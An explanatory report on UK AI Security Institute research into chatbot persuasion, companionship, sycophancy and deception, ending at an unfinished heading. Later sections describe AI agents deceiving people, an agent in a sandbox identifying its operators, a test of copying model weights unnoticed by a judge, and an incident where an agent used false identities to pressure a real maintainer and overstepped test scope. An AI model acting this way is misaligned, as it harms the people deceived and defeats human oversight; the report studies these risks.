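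Users asked for information or an explanation in 65% of the political messages and expressed an opinion or argued in 9%. After news organisations declared Trump the winner in November 2024, American users voiced opinions more often and used more emotional language, though they did not bring up politics much more often.

These figures suggest that few people go to a chatbot for a political argument. They are not estimates for the whole population, because the people in the collections had agreed to publish their chats, used a site for comparing models or shared a link. Even a small share of chatbot use is a large number of messages, given that ChatGPT handled about 18 billion a week in July 2025, according to OpenAI.

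### The institute's study of voters

The institute has studied this everyday use. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 British adults in the four days after the general election of 4 July 2024, with answers weighted to match the population. It found that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had asked a chatbot about current affairs or political issues.

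In its post about the study, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, AISI wrote that around one in eight voters had turned to chatbots for answers as the country went to the polls. This is a generous reading, because the question covered any current affairs over the previous four weeks, with the election as only one example. When the researchers asked everyone which sources they had used to find out about politics, only 9% picked chatbots, compared with 54% for television and 29% for internet search. Those who used chatbots for politics mostly liked them, and 87% called the information accurate.

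To find out whether chatbots really do inform people, the researchers ran a randomised trial with 1,147 people in the UK:

1. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy, on a scale from 1 to 7. The true statements came from reports by think tanks of varied political leanings.
2. The researchers picked two of the four topics at random for each person to research. The other two served as a comparison.
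3. Some 584 people did their research with a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral), and 563 used an ordinary search engine.
4. Everyone rated the statements again.

People became better informed whether they did their research with a chatbot or with search. Agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points in the chatbot group and 0.08 in the search group, while agreement with false statements fell by 0.18 points in the chatbot group and 0.10 in the search group. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes and search users about 20. The pattern was the same for all three model families. Changes in political opinions and in trust in institutions, experts and the media did not differ between the groups.

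Luettgau and colleagues concluded that chatbots increase knowledge "to the same extent" as search, which is slightly stronger than their data support. On their statistical model's scale, researching a topic had an effect of 0.26, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95% range from −0.09 to 0.13. They had decided beforehand to treat differences of up to 0.05 as negligible, but the range extends past that in both directions. The trial found no sign of a difference, although chatbots could still be moderately better or worse than search.

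In a separate trial with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o either to persuade the user of a randomly chosen view or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction changed people's knowledge more or less than GPT-4o's standard prompt did.

The researchers acknowledge that they studied one country, one election and a few models in short sessions. They left out models known to be strongly biased. Their chatbots could not search the web, though most chatbots now can. Search engines also now put AI summaries above their results, so the choice between a chatbot and a search engine is no longer so clear.

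### Why the voter study and the persuasion trials are compatible

The voter study and the persuasion trials tested different things. In the voter study, people chose what to ask, and an ordinary chatbot had no side to argue. The researchers compared it with a search engine and scored people on facts. Chatbots changed beliefs about as much as search did. In the persuasion trials, the researchers instructed the chatbot to win people over to a policy and compared the results with no persuasion.

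The trial with the persuasive prompt could easily have missed a strong persuasive effect, which could explain the apparent conflict that GPT-4o was told to persuade but seemed to achieve nothing extra. The chatbot argued for a side chosen at random. If it moved everyone 10 points towards its side, and its side was correct half of the time, half of the participants would become better informed and half worse informed, so the average change in knowledge would be zero. The factors that Luettgau and colleagues list for their analysis do not include which side the chatbot took.

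The study shows that ordinary use of mainstream chatbots in 2024 did not noticeably misinform people, but not what would happen if the company behind a chatbot, or someone who had gained control of it, gave it a political aim.

### Multiplying effect, persistence and reach

A simple formula combines the three quantities that matter:

lasting change in the electorate = effect × persistence × reach

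The effect size and persistence come from the 2025 cost study. It found a 13-point change in the share of people who support a policy, and about 5 of those points (38%) lasted. Reaching 100 people would therefore produce about 5 lasting supporters. Reach is assumed, and the table applies four values for it to an imaginary electorate of 10 million.

| Assumed reach | Lasting change (pp) | People |
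|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005 | 500 |
| 0.9%, the response to the Meta advert if everyone saw it | 0.045 | 4,500 |
| 13%, the share of British voters who consulted chatbots | 0.65 | 65,000 |
| 40% | 2 | 200,000 |

The result is proportional to reach and ranges from a few hundred people to enough to decide a close referendum. If only 14% of the effect remained outside the laboratory, the 65,000 people in the third row would fall to about 9,000. A rival chatbot with the same reach could cancel most of the change.

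The first two rows describe a campaign that has to attract people to its own chatbot. The evidence from Meta suggests it would struggle to get beyond 0.9%. A reach of 13% or more is realistic only for whoever controls an assistant that people already use, a danger that Chen, Kalla and Le also raise. They would not need to attract users, but the effect would probably be well below 13 points. Someone who asks for help with a tax form has not agreed to a long argument about immigration, and an assistant that started one would soon attract complaints. It would have to slant its ordinary answers instead. The trials described here did not measure how well that works, because their chatbots openly argued a case.

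## Does relying on chatbots for company or advice harm people?

Many people use chatbots for company, comfort or advice about their own lives. The AI Security Institute has run randomised trials that followed such people for up to a month. On average, their well-being was about the same afterwards as that of people who talked to a chatbot about something else. But some grew attached to the chatbot, and the trials were too small and too short to detect rare or slow-developing harm.

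### How many people turn to AI for support

In a survey of 2,028 British adults, one in three had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. About 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The respondents were signing up for the month-long trial led by Hannah Rose Kirk, a researcher at Oxford and the institute. Her team matched them to the census on age, gender and ethnicity, but people willing to talk to an AI every weekday for a month may well be keener on chatbots than the general population.

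The question was also broad, so chatting with a smart speaker could count as social interaction. After chatbots, people most often used voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, according to Tech World BD's *One in three use AI for emotional support* (2025). Among those who had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, 68% had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a product made for companionship.

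Other surveys give very different numbers, mostly because they measure different things. The Bennett School (2025) at Cambridge surveyed 750 people in the UK and found that nearly one in 20 relied on AI for emotional support and one in 50 had chosen an AI companion's company over a real person's. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* reports that one in four regular users look to AI for meaningful conversation. Among 18 to 24-year-olds, 79% had used an AI companion, according to Electronic Specifier's *Four in five young people in the UK*. About one adult in 20 or 25 seems to use AI for company or support daily or to depend on it, and a much larger group tries it occasionally.

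The AI Security Institute also studied a Reddit community for users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. Negative posts spiked whenever the service went down, and some users described symptoms of withdrawal. Outages are unusually informative because they cut off all users at once, whatever their mood. But people also complain when their email goes down, and users who weren't bothered had no reason to post. The posts show that some users are distressed without the app, but not how many.

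Most people disapprove of close relationships with AI, at least in principle. In March 2024 the institute and the polling company Deltapoll surveyed 1,583 British adults for the AI Security Institute's *Should AI systems behave like people?*. Half the respondents saw each statement in a reversed form, because people tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them. The results were:

- 61% opposed chatbots expressing emotions such as joy or loneliness, and 19% accepted it.
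- 65% opposed people forming relationships with AI even if it eased loneliness, and 17% were in favour.
- 52% had no objection to a chatbot claiming to be "happy to help".

The people who object may not be the ones who use AI for company, or some may disapprove and do it anyway. Disapproval isn't evidence of harm. When Kirk's team asked its own volunteers similar questions a year later, 56% fell into a group the researchers called enthusiasts, though even they averaged only 58 out of 100 for wanting warm, human-like AI.

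### Friendliness as a dose

To find out whether a friendly chatbot causes attachment, researchers need chatbots that differ in friendliness and little else. Kirk and colleagues varied friendliness with a steering vector, a direction that they added to the model's internal activations. They could have instructed the chatbot to be friendly, but a user can undo that by asking it to behave differently.

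A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each piece of text, a layer passes on a long list of numbers, the activations, and the next layer works from them. Adding a second list of the same length shifts everything that the later layers compute. If researchers choose that second list well, the model's replies change in one respect and stay much the same in others. Kirk's team found a suitable list as follows:

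1. They had three language models write test cases, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. The warm replies showed humour, personality, simulated emotion or claims of lived experience, and took an interest in the user. After discarding weak cases and splitting up longer conversations, the team had 16,141 examples.
2. They adjusted a vector, *v*, until adding it at one layer of the model made the warm replies more likely and the cold ones less likely. Subtracting it had to do the reverse.
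3. They repeated this at various layers of two versions of Meta's Llama. They kept the vector that changed friendliness most for the least loss of coherence, which was at layer 31 of the 70-billion-parameter version.
4. They multiplied the vector by a number, λ, which sets the dose. If *A* stands for the normal activations, the steered ones are *A* + λ*v*. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, at 1 it is at its warmest and at −1 at its coldest.
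5. They had 297 people rate and rank conversations at different doses. Perceived friendliness rose in a straight line with λ, with no significant loss of coherence.

The second step needs a score to improve on. Let *G* be the logarithm of the number of times likelier a reply becomes when the vector is added. The training minimises

−log σ(0.1 × [*G*(warm) − *G*(cold)]), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

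A vector that does nothing scores 0.693. A vector that doubles the probability of the warm reply and halves that of the cold one has a difference in *G* of 1.39 and gets a better score of 0.626. The training randomly subtracts the vector instead of adding it and reverses the sign of the difference, which trains the same vector to work in both directions.

Steering controlled a chatbot's friendliness more firmly than instructions did. When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner halfway through a conversation, the strongly steered Llama's friendliness shifted by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Chatbots that had only been instructed how friendly to be shifted by about four points.

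However, the vector also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. On a test of sycophancy, the model scored 37% at λ = −1.5 and 89% at λ = 1.5. The trial used a narrower range, from −1 to 1, but its warmer chatbots still agreed with users more. Kirk and colleagues note that Lujain Ibrahim and others had already found that training models to be warm makes them more sycophantic. The trial can't separate the effects of warmth and sycophancy, and companies that make a product friendlier may not be able to either.

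Kirk's team also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same friendliness scale. Scores rose by almost one point out of ten per year, and the median 2025 model's score matched that of a dose of 0.28.

### A month of conversations

Between April and June 2025, 2,028 adults signed up to talk to one of the steered chatbots for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Software randomly assigned each person to one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), to a chatbot with or without a memory of past conversations, and to a type of topic. Half talked about their health, career or relationships, and half debated British policy. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later, bringing the total to 3,534. Of those who started the daily conversations, 91% stayed to the end, and no group lost noticeably more people than the others.

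The table mainly compares the two warm doses with the two cold ones, and also compares personal topics with political ones. All outcomes are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm compared with cold chatbot | Personal compared with political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (could be chance) |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (could be chance) | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
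| Relying on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Intending to seek AI company in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.0 | +5.4 |

People found the warm chatbots better company but no more useful. Reliance depended more on the topic than on the chatbot's manner, partly because the researchers measured it by asking whether people had acted on the AI's advice that week. Someone who has discussed their insomnia has more advice to act on than someone who has debated rail ownership. Giving the chatbots memory made little difference to most outcomes, and people felt that the warm chatbots knew them better even when those chatbots had no memory.

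### Wanting more, liking less

Psychologists distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to continue). The two usually go together, but in gambling or drug dependence people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues looked for this pattern in their data.

After the first session, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the lead had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. This matters because companies commonly train models on people's preferences in single conversations, when friendliness is most appealing.

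Participants came to want the conversations more over time. Each week they rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. Those with warm chatbots gave ratings 6 points higher on average, and ratings rose by about 2 points a week in every group, slightly faster with warm chatbots. Over the same weeks, participants felt less and less understood.

However, most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. People are often sad when something they enjoy ends, even if they don't depend on it. A steady rise from the first week would have been better evidence of growing dependence.

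Two other measures add some support. People who had talked to warm chatbots for a month were more likely to say that they would seek AI company in future, but a single conversation had no such effect a month later. At the end of the study, participants could spend unpaid time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. Those who had talked for a month were twice as likely to do so as those who had one conversation. But people with the coldest chatbots also said goodbye unusually often, so the average difference between warm and cold could be due to chance. Some people may have said goodbye only out of politeness.

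Attachment peaked at a dose of 0.5 and was lower at 1. Kirk's team compares this with the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. The exact peak is uncertain because the study tested only five doses, but the typical 2025 model, at 0.28, was already more than halfway from neutral to 0.5.

The researchers also classified participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. For 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the team describes as signs of dependency. Warm chatbots made this pattern more common than cold ones did, by about 4 percentage points, or one extra person for every 23 who had a warm chatbot. Combining a warm chatbot with personal topics raised the share by about 9 points compared with a cold chatbot and politics, or one extra person in every 11.

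Epidemiologists call this ratio the "number needed to harm", but the term is too strong here. The classification depends only on the direction of each trend, so someone whose enjoyment fell from 70 to 69 while their sadness rose from 40 to 41 would count. The researchers also could not observe compulsive use, because they set the schedule and paid people to keep to it. A summary published with Gausen's talk describes "addiction-like patterns". Kirk and colleagues more cautiously suggest that time spent with AI may simply displace healthier activities. They point out that a stronger dose of a drug usually creates more dependence, whereas the warmest chatbots put people off.

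### Well-being after a month

The warm chatbots lifted people's mood by about 2.5 points more than the cold ones right after a conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month. To check for lasting effects, Kirk's team combined answers to standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being into scores for emotional and social health.

The warm chatbots made no detectable difference to either. For emotional health, the estimated difference between warm and cold chatbots was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% range of −0.05 to 0.05. This rules out all but a tiny average effect of friendliness over a month. It doesn't rule out an effect of chatbot use itself, since both groups used one.

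At the end of the month, people who discussed personal topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the political group had improved and the personal group had not changed. Kirk's team therefore suggests that emotional conversations with AI carry an "opportunity cost" rather than doing direct damage.

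I would put little weight on that explanation. The researchers did not randomly decide who had one conversation and who had twenty, so the two groups may have differed from the start. One of the numbers for the political group is also probably a misprint, because the estimate is 0.09 with a published range of 0.08 to 0.25, and an estimate normally sits near the middle of its range. The randomised result, that talking about personal problems for a month was no better for people than debating policy, is more reliable.

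### Acting on a chatbot's advice

People can also rely on a chatbot by following its advice, without being attached to it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. Their chatbots differed in whether they had instructions based on good therapeutic practice, gave specific or general advice, and had personal details about the user. A control group talked about hobbies. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

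By then, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. People were evidently counting many small suggestions, such as a new recipe, so the 16-point gap is more informative than the 75.6% figure. Giving the chatbot personal details raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. The figures are also self-reported, and some people may have wanted to seem like they follow through.

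Luettgau and colleagues concluded that people don't adjust their reliance on AI to the stakes, because more than 60% followed even high-stakes advice. Their data on this are thin. An AI system rated the stakes, and only seven people received advice in the top category, too few for the researchers to chart. People with the most severe problems were also the least likely to follow the advice, at 62%. People also seem to weigh what chatbots tell them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which participants rarely adopted moral advice from AI when the reasons for it were poor.

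Very little of the advice was dangerous. Clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors helped to train a filter that checked each message before the participant saw it. The researchers later judged that 0.09% of messages contained potentially harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one such message. The filter made the trial safer than using an ordinary chatbot, so the trial's results can't show that ordinary chatbots are safe.

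The advice did not make people feel better either. Straight after the conversation, the advice groups felt slightly worse than the hobby group, but the difference had gone two to three weeks later. The paper's abstract describes this as a temporary reduction in well-being, but the hobby chat had made people feel slightly better, which probably explains some of the gap. People who followed the advice felt better than people who didn't. But this difference was at least as large in the hobby group, so following the advice may just be a sign of being motivated or optimistic.

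The researchers also used two short screening questionnaires for depression and anxiety to check whether individual participants had got worse. In every group, including the hobby group, between 6% and 8% of people worsened by a meaningful amount or crossed the score at which a doctor would look further. The trial therefore gives no sign that the advice was the cause.

Even so, the control group was small. If the nine groups were about the same size, it had roughly 250 people, and the comparison is uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way. Advice from the chatbot could have raised the rate of deterioration from 7% to 9% without the trial detecting it.

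### When the chatbot takes your side

Whether advice helps depends partly on the adviser's willingness to disagree. In *Ask don't tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, including Summerfield and Luettgau (2026), tested how the wording of a message affects sycophancy. They compared questions with messages that stated a view, and varied how certain the user sounded. For instance, a user might ask whether their sister was unfair, say she was, say they believe she was, or say they are convinced of it.

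The chatbots were much more sycophantic when people stated a view than when they asked a question. Sycophancy increased as people sounded more certain, and increased further when they phrased the view in the first person. It fell significantly when the researchers told the models to turn the user's statement into a question before answering, which worked better than telling them not to be sycophantic. A user can do the same by asking "Was my sister unfair?" instead of saying "My sister was unfair."

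This suggests that people who are already sure of themselves, and perhaps most in need of a second opinion, are the least likely to get one. Researchers elsewhere have found a similar pattern in the points chatbots raise. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) analysed 10,022 conversations and found that a chatbot's first reply was 23 percentage points more likely to raise points in favour of an option if the user was leaning towards it, which would give the user a one-sided list even if every point were true.

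Flattery may affect behaviour too. In the advice trial, overall sycophancy was not linked to whether people followed the advice. When Luettgau's team looked at the components of sycophancy separately, people whose chatbot flattered them more were more likely to follow its advice. But the researchers looked for this link only after seeing the data, and they didn't vary the flattery at random.

Other researchers have varied how much a chatbot agrees with its users, and their results are more worrying than the institute's. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares an AI that affirmed people's views with a neutral one that had the same instructions on tone and style. This separates the effect of agreement from that of warmth, which Kirk's trial could not do. The paper's title gives the result. Akbulut and colleagues also cite research by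 Myra Cheng and others in which sycophantic advice made people less inclined to act for others' benefit in a conflict. If so, the harm could fall on the other person in the conflict, who never used the chatbot and would not appear in a trial that measured only the user's well-being.

Sycophancy may not be simple to fix. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) points out that standard tests score how far a model gives way to the user, with zero as the best result, so they can't detect a model that has started to disagree for the sake of it. According to *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026), training against sycophancy can also make a model worse at changing its answer when it should, such as when the user is right.

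### The evidence that chatbots help

Many users say chatbots have helped them. The Bennett School quotes people who credit ChatGPT with helping them through panic attacks and breakups, including one who says it "singlehandedly" made her less anxious about dating, health and work. These accounts deserve some weight because users know things about their own lives that questionnaires don't capture, but people who felt no better rarely post about it.

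There is also evidence that the advice itself is good. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), which reports two studies with 210 participants, experts compared AI advice on well-being with the most popular answers on Reddit and ranked the AI advice higher overall, as well as for effectiveness and warmth. The paper also reports that GPT-4o beat its successor, GPT-5, on every measure except sycophancy. Good advice doesn't guarantee a good outcome, as Luettgau's trial shows, and popular Reddit comments are not the same as advice from a friend who knows you. Cheng's team also found that AI advice was more sycophantic than advice from ordinary people.

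Kirk and colleagues cite earlier work that links chatbots with better mood, less loneliness and, among students, fewer suicidal thoughts. Some of that work concerns short-term effects, which fits their own finding that conversations lift mood briefly. Luettgau's team writes that specialised products for depression and anxiety have been tested in many trials, but that there is no consensus yet on whether they work in the long run. The institute tested general-purpose models, so its results are not evidence for or against those products.

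The institute's trials may also understate the benefits for people who need help most. Their participants came from the general population, and people who are already fairly content have little room to improve. Neither trial randomly assigned anyone to have no conversation. Someone with nobody to call would have no conversation without a chatbot, so comparing it with a GPT-4o chat about gardening could miss some of the benefit to them.

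### What an average can hide

Kirk and colleagues mention lawsuits that followed the deaths of young chatbot users, and Luettgau's team refers to cases where people blame conversations with AI for psychosis or suicide. The institute's trials cannot confirm or refute these claims.

If daily use of AI for emotional support caused a serious crisis in one person in 10,000 (an invented figure), a trial of 2,000 people would have an 82% chance of including no cases. Yet about 2.2 million people, or 4% of Britain's roughly 55 million adults, use AI this way every day, and about 220 of them would have a crisis. As a rule of thumb, if none of *n* participants suffers a given harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For 2,000 participants that is one in 670. With hundreds of millions of people using these products, a harm at that rate would affect a lot of them.

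The trials also excluded much of what makes the reported cases alarming. Luettgau's participants had one 20-minute conversation, mostly about minor problems. Kirk's had five to ten minutes a day, whereas a devoted user of a companion app may spend hours. Researchers have good ethical reasons for such limits, but the limits make their chatbots safer than the ones people use outside trials. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind saw the model escalate the emotional content of some conversations during a pilot for a five-day trial of relationship advice. They rightly rewrote its instructions before the main trial of 992 people, so the main trial could not show how often an ordinary chatbot would make someone's distress worse.

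An average can conceal harm to vulnerable people, who may respond differently from everyone else. If a chatbot made one person in 20 worse by half a standard deviation and left the others unchanged, the average would fall by 0.025 standard deviations, well within the uncertainty of Kirk's estimate. A larger trial wouldn't necessarily solve the problem unless it recruited people who were already depressed, isolated or prone to delusions, and such a trial would need close medical supervision. Short questionnaires also can't diagnose illness, so the 6% to 8% who deteriorated in the advice trial had worse scores but were not confirmed to be ill.

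None of these trials studied children. Kirk's team recruited only adults, and Luettgau's and Akbulut's trials both recruited paid participants through Prolific. Kirk and colleagues cite a report that as many as 70% of American teenagers use AI companions. A teenager with less experience of friendship may take a chatbot's constant approval as normal, or may drop the app within a week. Trials on adults give little basis for choosing between these guesses. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) recommends that the AI Security Institute work out suitable age limits for social and romantic AI, follow users over longer periods and ask companies what share of their traffic is companionship. The companies' records would be most useful for studying the rare cases.

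## Can AI deceive people, and does that feed other security threats?

Gausen's team has also studied deliberate deception, using a game that about 16,000 people played, roughly one in six of the participants in the experiments she described. Outsiders have had little chance to check the result, because Gausen announced it in a couple of sentences of her December 2025 talk and AISI seems not to have published a paper. By late November 2026, AISI had not posted about it on its blog either.

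### How the game works

The AI Security Institute described the design in its research agenda, before it announced any result. A detective chats with a target to work out the target's gender, and can ask anything. The researchers tell the target either to be honest or to deceive, so the detective also has to judge whether the answers are true. Either player can be a person or a chatbot that the researchers made as humanlike as they could.

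If half of the targets lie, a detective who asks for the target's gender and believes the answer will be right half of the time, no better than chance. To do better, the detective has to spot the lies or pick up other clues, such as what the target says about their daily life. A player's results as detective therefore show how well they read people and get them to reveal information, and their results as target show how well they lie.

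Gausen said in her talk that people had an incentive not to share information if their partner was an AI, a rule the agenda had not mentioned. She didn't say how large the incentive was, or whether the secret was still the person's gender. The rule means people have to judge whether their partner is an AI as well as decide how much to reveal. A chatbot can succeed by passing as human, or by getting a suspicious person to talk anyway.

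The difference matters for safety, as an example with two hypothetical chatbots shows. Suppose 80% of people share the secret if they think their partner is human.

- Chatbot A fools 70% of people and gets the secret from 30% of the rest. Its success rate is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65%.
- Chatbot B fools only half of people but gets the secret from half of the rest. Its success rate is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%.

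If the law forced every chatbot to identify itself and nobody could evade it, A's success rate would fall to 30% but B's only to 50%. Gausen reported only one overall result, so we can't tell whether the institute's chatbots were more like A or B.

### What "superhuman" means here

Gausen called AI systems "superhuman in the ability to extract secret information from users", but named no models and gave no scores. The claim presumably means that chatbots got the information more often than human players did. Comparing AI with people is a strength of the game, because it helps show whether AI would make fraud easier.

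With so many participants, even a small lead could count as superhuman. Suppose 4,000 human detectives and 4,000 AI detectives each made one guess, and the humans were right 60% of the time. The standard error of the difference would be about 1.1 percentage points, so a 3-point lead for AI would be statistically significant, even though it would mean only three more correct guesses in every hundred.

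The human players were probably not especially skilled either, since the institute usually recruits ordinary people online. A police interviewer or an experienced fraudster might be much better at this game, and Gausen didn't mention testing anyone like that.

It is also unclear how much the result has to do with lying, since a player can coax out a secret without saying anything false. According to the summary on the talk's web page, AI systems "beat humans at deception", which is a broader claim than Gausen made in the talk. The chatbots presumably hid that they were AI, which is a form of deception, but the researchers had built them to seem human.

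If the secret was still gender, it was an unusual one, because gender generally has one of two answers and people give clues to it without meaning to. People would have to decide to type a password, so a chatbot that is good at guessing their gender may be no better than a human at getting their password.

### Spotting secrets, keeping them and catching liars

Other researchers have also found that AI is good at working out secrets. Mustafa Karabag and Ufuk Topcu had language models play The Chameleon, a board game in which every player but one knows a secret word. Those players give hints to prove they know it, while the remaining player, the chameleon, tries to guess it. AI chameleons guessed the word about 87% of the time, according to the Center for Autonomy at UT Austin's *Study Shows Strategic Weakness in AI During Deception Games* (2025). But the models that knew the word gave too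 much away, which must have made guessing easier, so an AI that is good at extracting secrets may still be poor at keeping its own.

Some AI models are better than others at deceiving other models. *Among Us* (2025) had AI systems play the game of that name, in which some crew members are secretly impostors. The researchers rated the models over 2,054 games using Elo, the chess system that rates players by whom they beat. The most advanced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, did well at deception. Models trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and reward, were better at deceiving than at detecting deception. But Elo only compares players within one pool, so these ratings can't show whether the models would fool a person.

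People seem to struggle to catch a lying AI. In *RogueAI* (2026), players read a fictional case, questioned two AI agents, one truthful and one lying, and then named the liar. They could switch freely between the agents but had a limited number of turns with each. They were right in 56.6% of 415 sessions, compared with 50% for guessing, and the true rate is probably between 52% and 61%. Players couldn't check an agent's story against the outside world, as a suspicious customer could by ringing the bank, so people might do better in real life.

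A chatbot is less able to deceive people if it discloses that it is an AI. The AI Security Institute warns that people who don't know whether they are talking to an AI may share sensitive information more freely and trust advice too much. In June 2026 its researchers released *RealityTest* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues), which tests whether models disclose that they are AI when someone asks. It is based on the ways real users probe a chatbot's identity, in five languages and in both text and speech, whereas earlier tests typically used machine-written questions in English text. Honest answers would protect people who use mainstream products as the companies intend, but a fraudster can tell a model to claim to be human and can look for a model that will do it.

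### Why influence might matter for other threats

Many safeguards depend on a person who approves a payment, resets a password, reviews a change to a program or decides to shut a system down. If an AI can persuade that person to make the wrong decision, the safeguard fails even if the software works perfectly. This is why Gausen describes influence as "foundational" to other AI risks. Her two examples are loss of control and weight exfiltration, which means copying the numbers that make up a trained model so that someone else, or the AI itself, can run it elsewhere.

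The institute plans to apply its influence research to cyber-attacks, because attackers can use social engineering, or tricking people instead of breaking into machines. Its criminal misuse team planned to test whether AI-generated audio, images and video could help scammers impersonate people. The institute also described the skills used in the deception game, such as reading people's intentions and manipulating them to reach a goal, as "a critical link in the risk chain" for loss of control.

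The importance of a link in an attack depends on how much harder the attack would be without it. Suppose an attacker can get into a company's network by breaking its software, which works 10% of the time, or by tricking an employee, which works 30% of the time. If the two are independent, an attacker who tries both succeeds 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 37% of the time. If employees never fell for a trick, that would drop to 10%.

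Suppose AI becomes good enough at hacking to break the software 90% of the time. An attacker who tries both the software and the employees then succeeds 93% of the time, and employees who were never deceived would cut that only to 90%. Gausen's argument is therefore strongest for well-defended systems, where the people are easier to get past than the software. Influence matters less as hacking improves and more as software defences improve, so its importance in these threats could change quickly.

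### One chain, step by step

An attacker could use AI to steal a company's data by deceiving one of its employees. This attack has five steps, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

1. The AI works out whom to approach. There is some evidence that it can. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its sandboxes, or isolated test environments, had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite initial countermeasures.
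2. The AI contacts the employee and passes as someone trustworthy. Gausen's result suggests that chatbots can get strangers to talk, possibly by seeming human. Passing as a particular colleague is harder. *Who are you?* (2026) sets out a way to test it, in which friends of one of the researchers chat with both him and an AI that imitates him, without knowing that an AI is involved. One man and his friends are a very small sample, though.
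3. The employee reveals something or does something. The evidence here covers only small requests. People gave up information in the game, and in the institute's other experiments they signed petitions and donated part of a bonus. None of this required them to break an employer's rules, and staff with security training may be harder to fool.
4. The AI uses that access to move through the company's computers. This step has the best evidence. According to the AI Security Institute, in 2025 models began to complete cyber tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience. In 2026 GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations from start to finish.
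5. Nobody stops it in time. The evidence for this is weak. The institute has built a test in which a model must copy out another model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without a language model that acts as judge noticing. But an automated judge is a poor stand-in for a company's security team.

None of these tests covers the whole chain. If each of the five steps worked 70% of the time, the attack would succeed about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). But an AI can easily repeat an attempt, and the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts would be more than 97%. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because each one gives somebody another chance to report it and put the company on its guard.

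### An attempt outside the laboratory

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in July 2026 an AI agent in one of the institute's cyber tests used false identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project, who refused to comply.

The deception game shows what AI can do when researchers assign it a role. This agent tried to deceive a person to solve a technical problem, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Gausen had described this kind of link between deception and other security threats seven months earlier, but here no criminal was directing the AI. The attempt failed because a person was careful. AISI acknowledged that in several cases attempts had failed only narrowly, and because of human vigilance rather than a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

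The incident can't show how common such behaviour is. Agents went beyond the scope of the test in 10 of 122 runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions the institute counted. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, conditions the public doesn't get. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution, but agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. The incident also reveals little about how easily people fall for such approaches, because one maintainer's refusal doesn't predict how others would respond.

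AISI was also unsure whether the agent knew it was dealing with a real person. If it thought the exercise was fictional, it behaved deceptively but arguably lacked the intent that Gausen's definition requires. This distinction matters for explaining the model's behaviour, but much less for the maintainer, who would have faced the same pressure either way.

In September the institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other people rely on) more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. So Mythos 5 is not the only model that oversteps. However, a simulation can't show whether a real maintainer would have given in.

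## How does the institute study effects on society as a whole?

Researchers can study persuasion, attachment and deception by having individuals talk to a chatbot, because these happen to one person at a time. Other effects arise only when many people and firms use AI at once, so testing one model or running a trial with individual users would not reveal them. *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, AISI's October 2024 invitation to researchers, describes these as risks "beyond the capabilities of individual models". One such risk is that many interacting AI agents, which can take actions such as sending emails or moving money, might destabilise markets.

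### A bank whose customers all use the same agent

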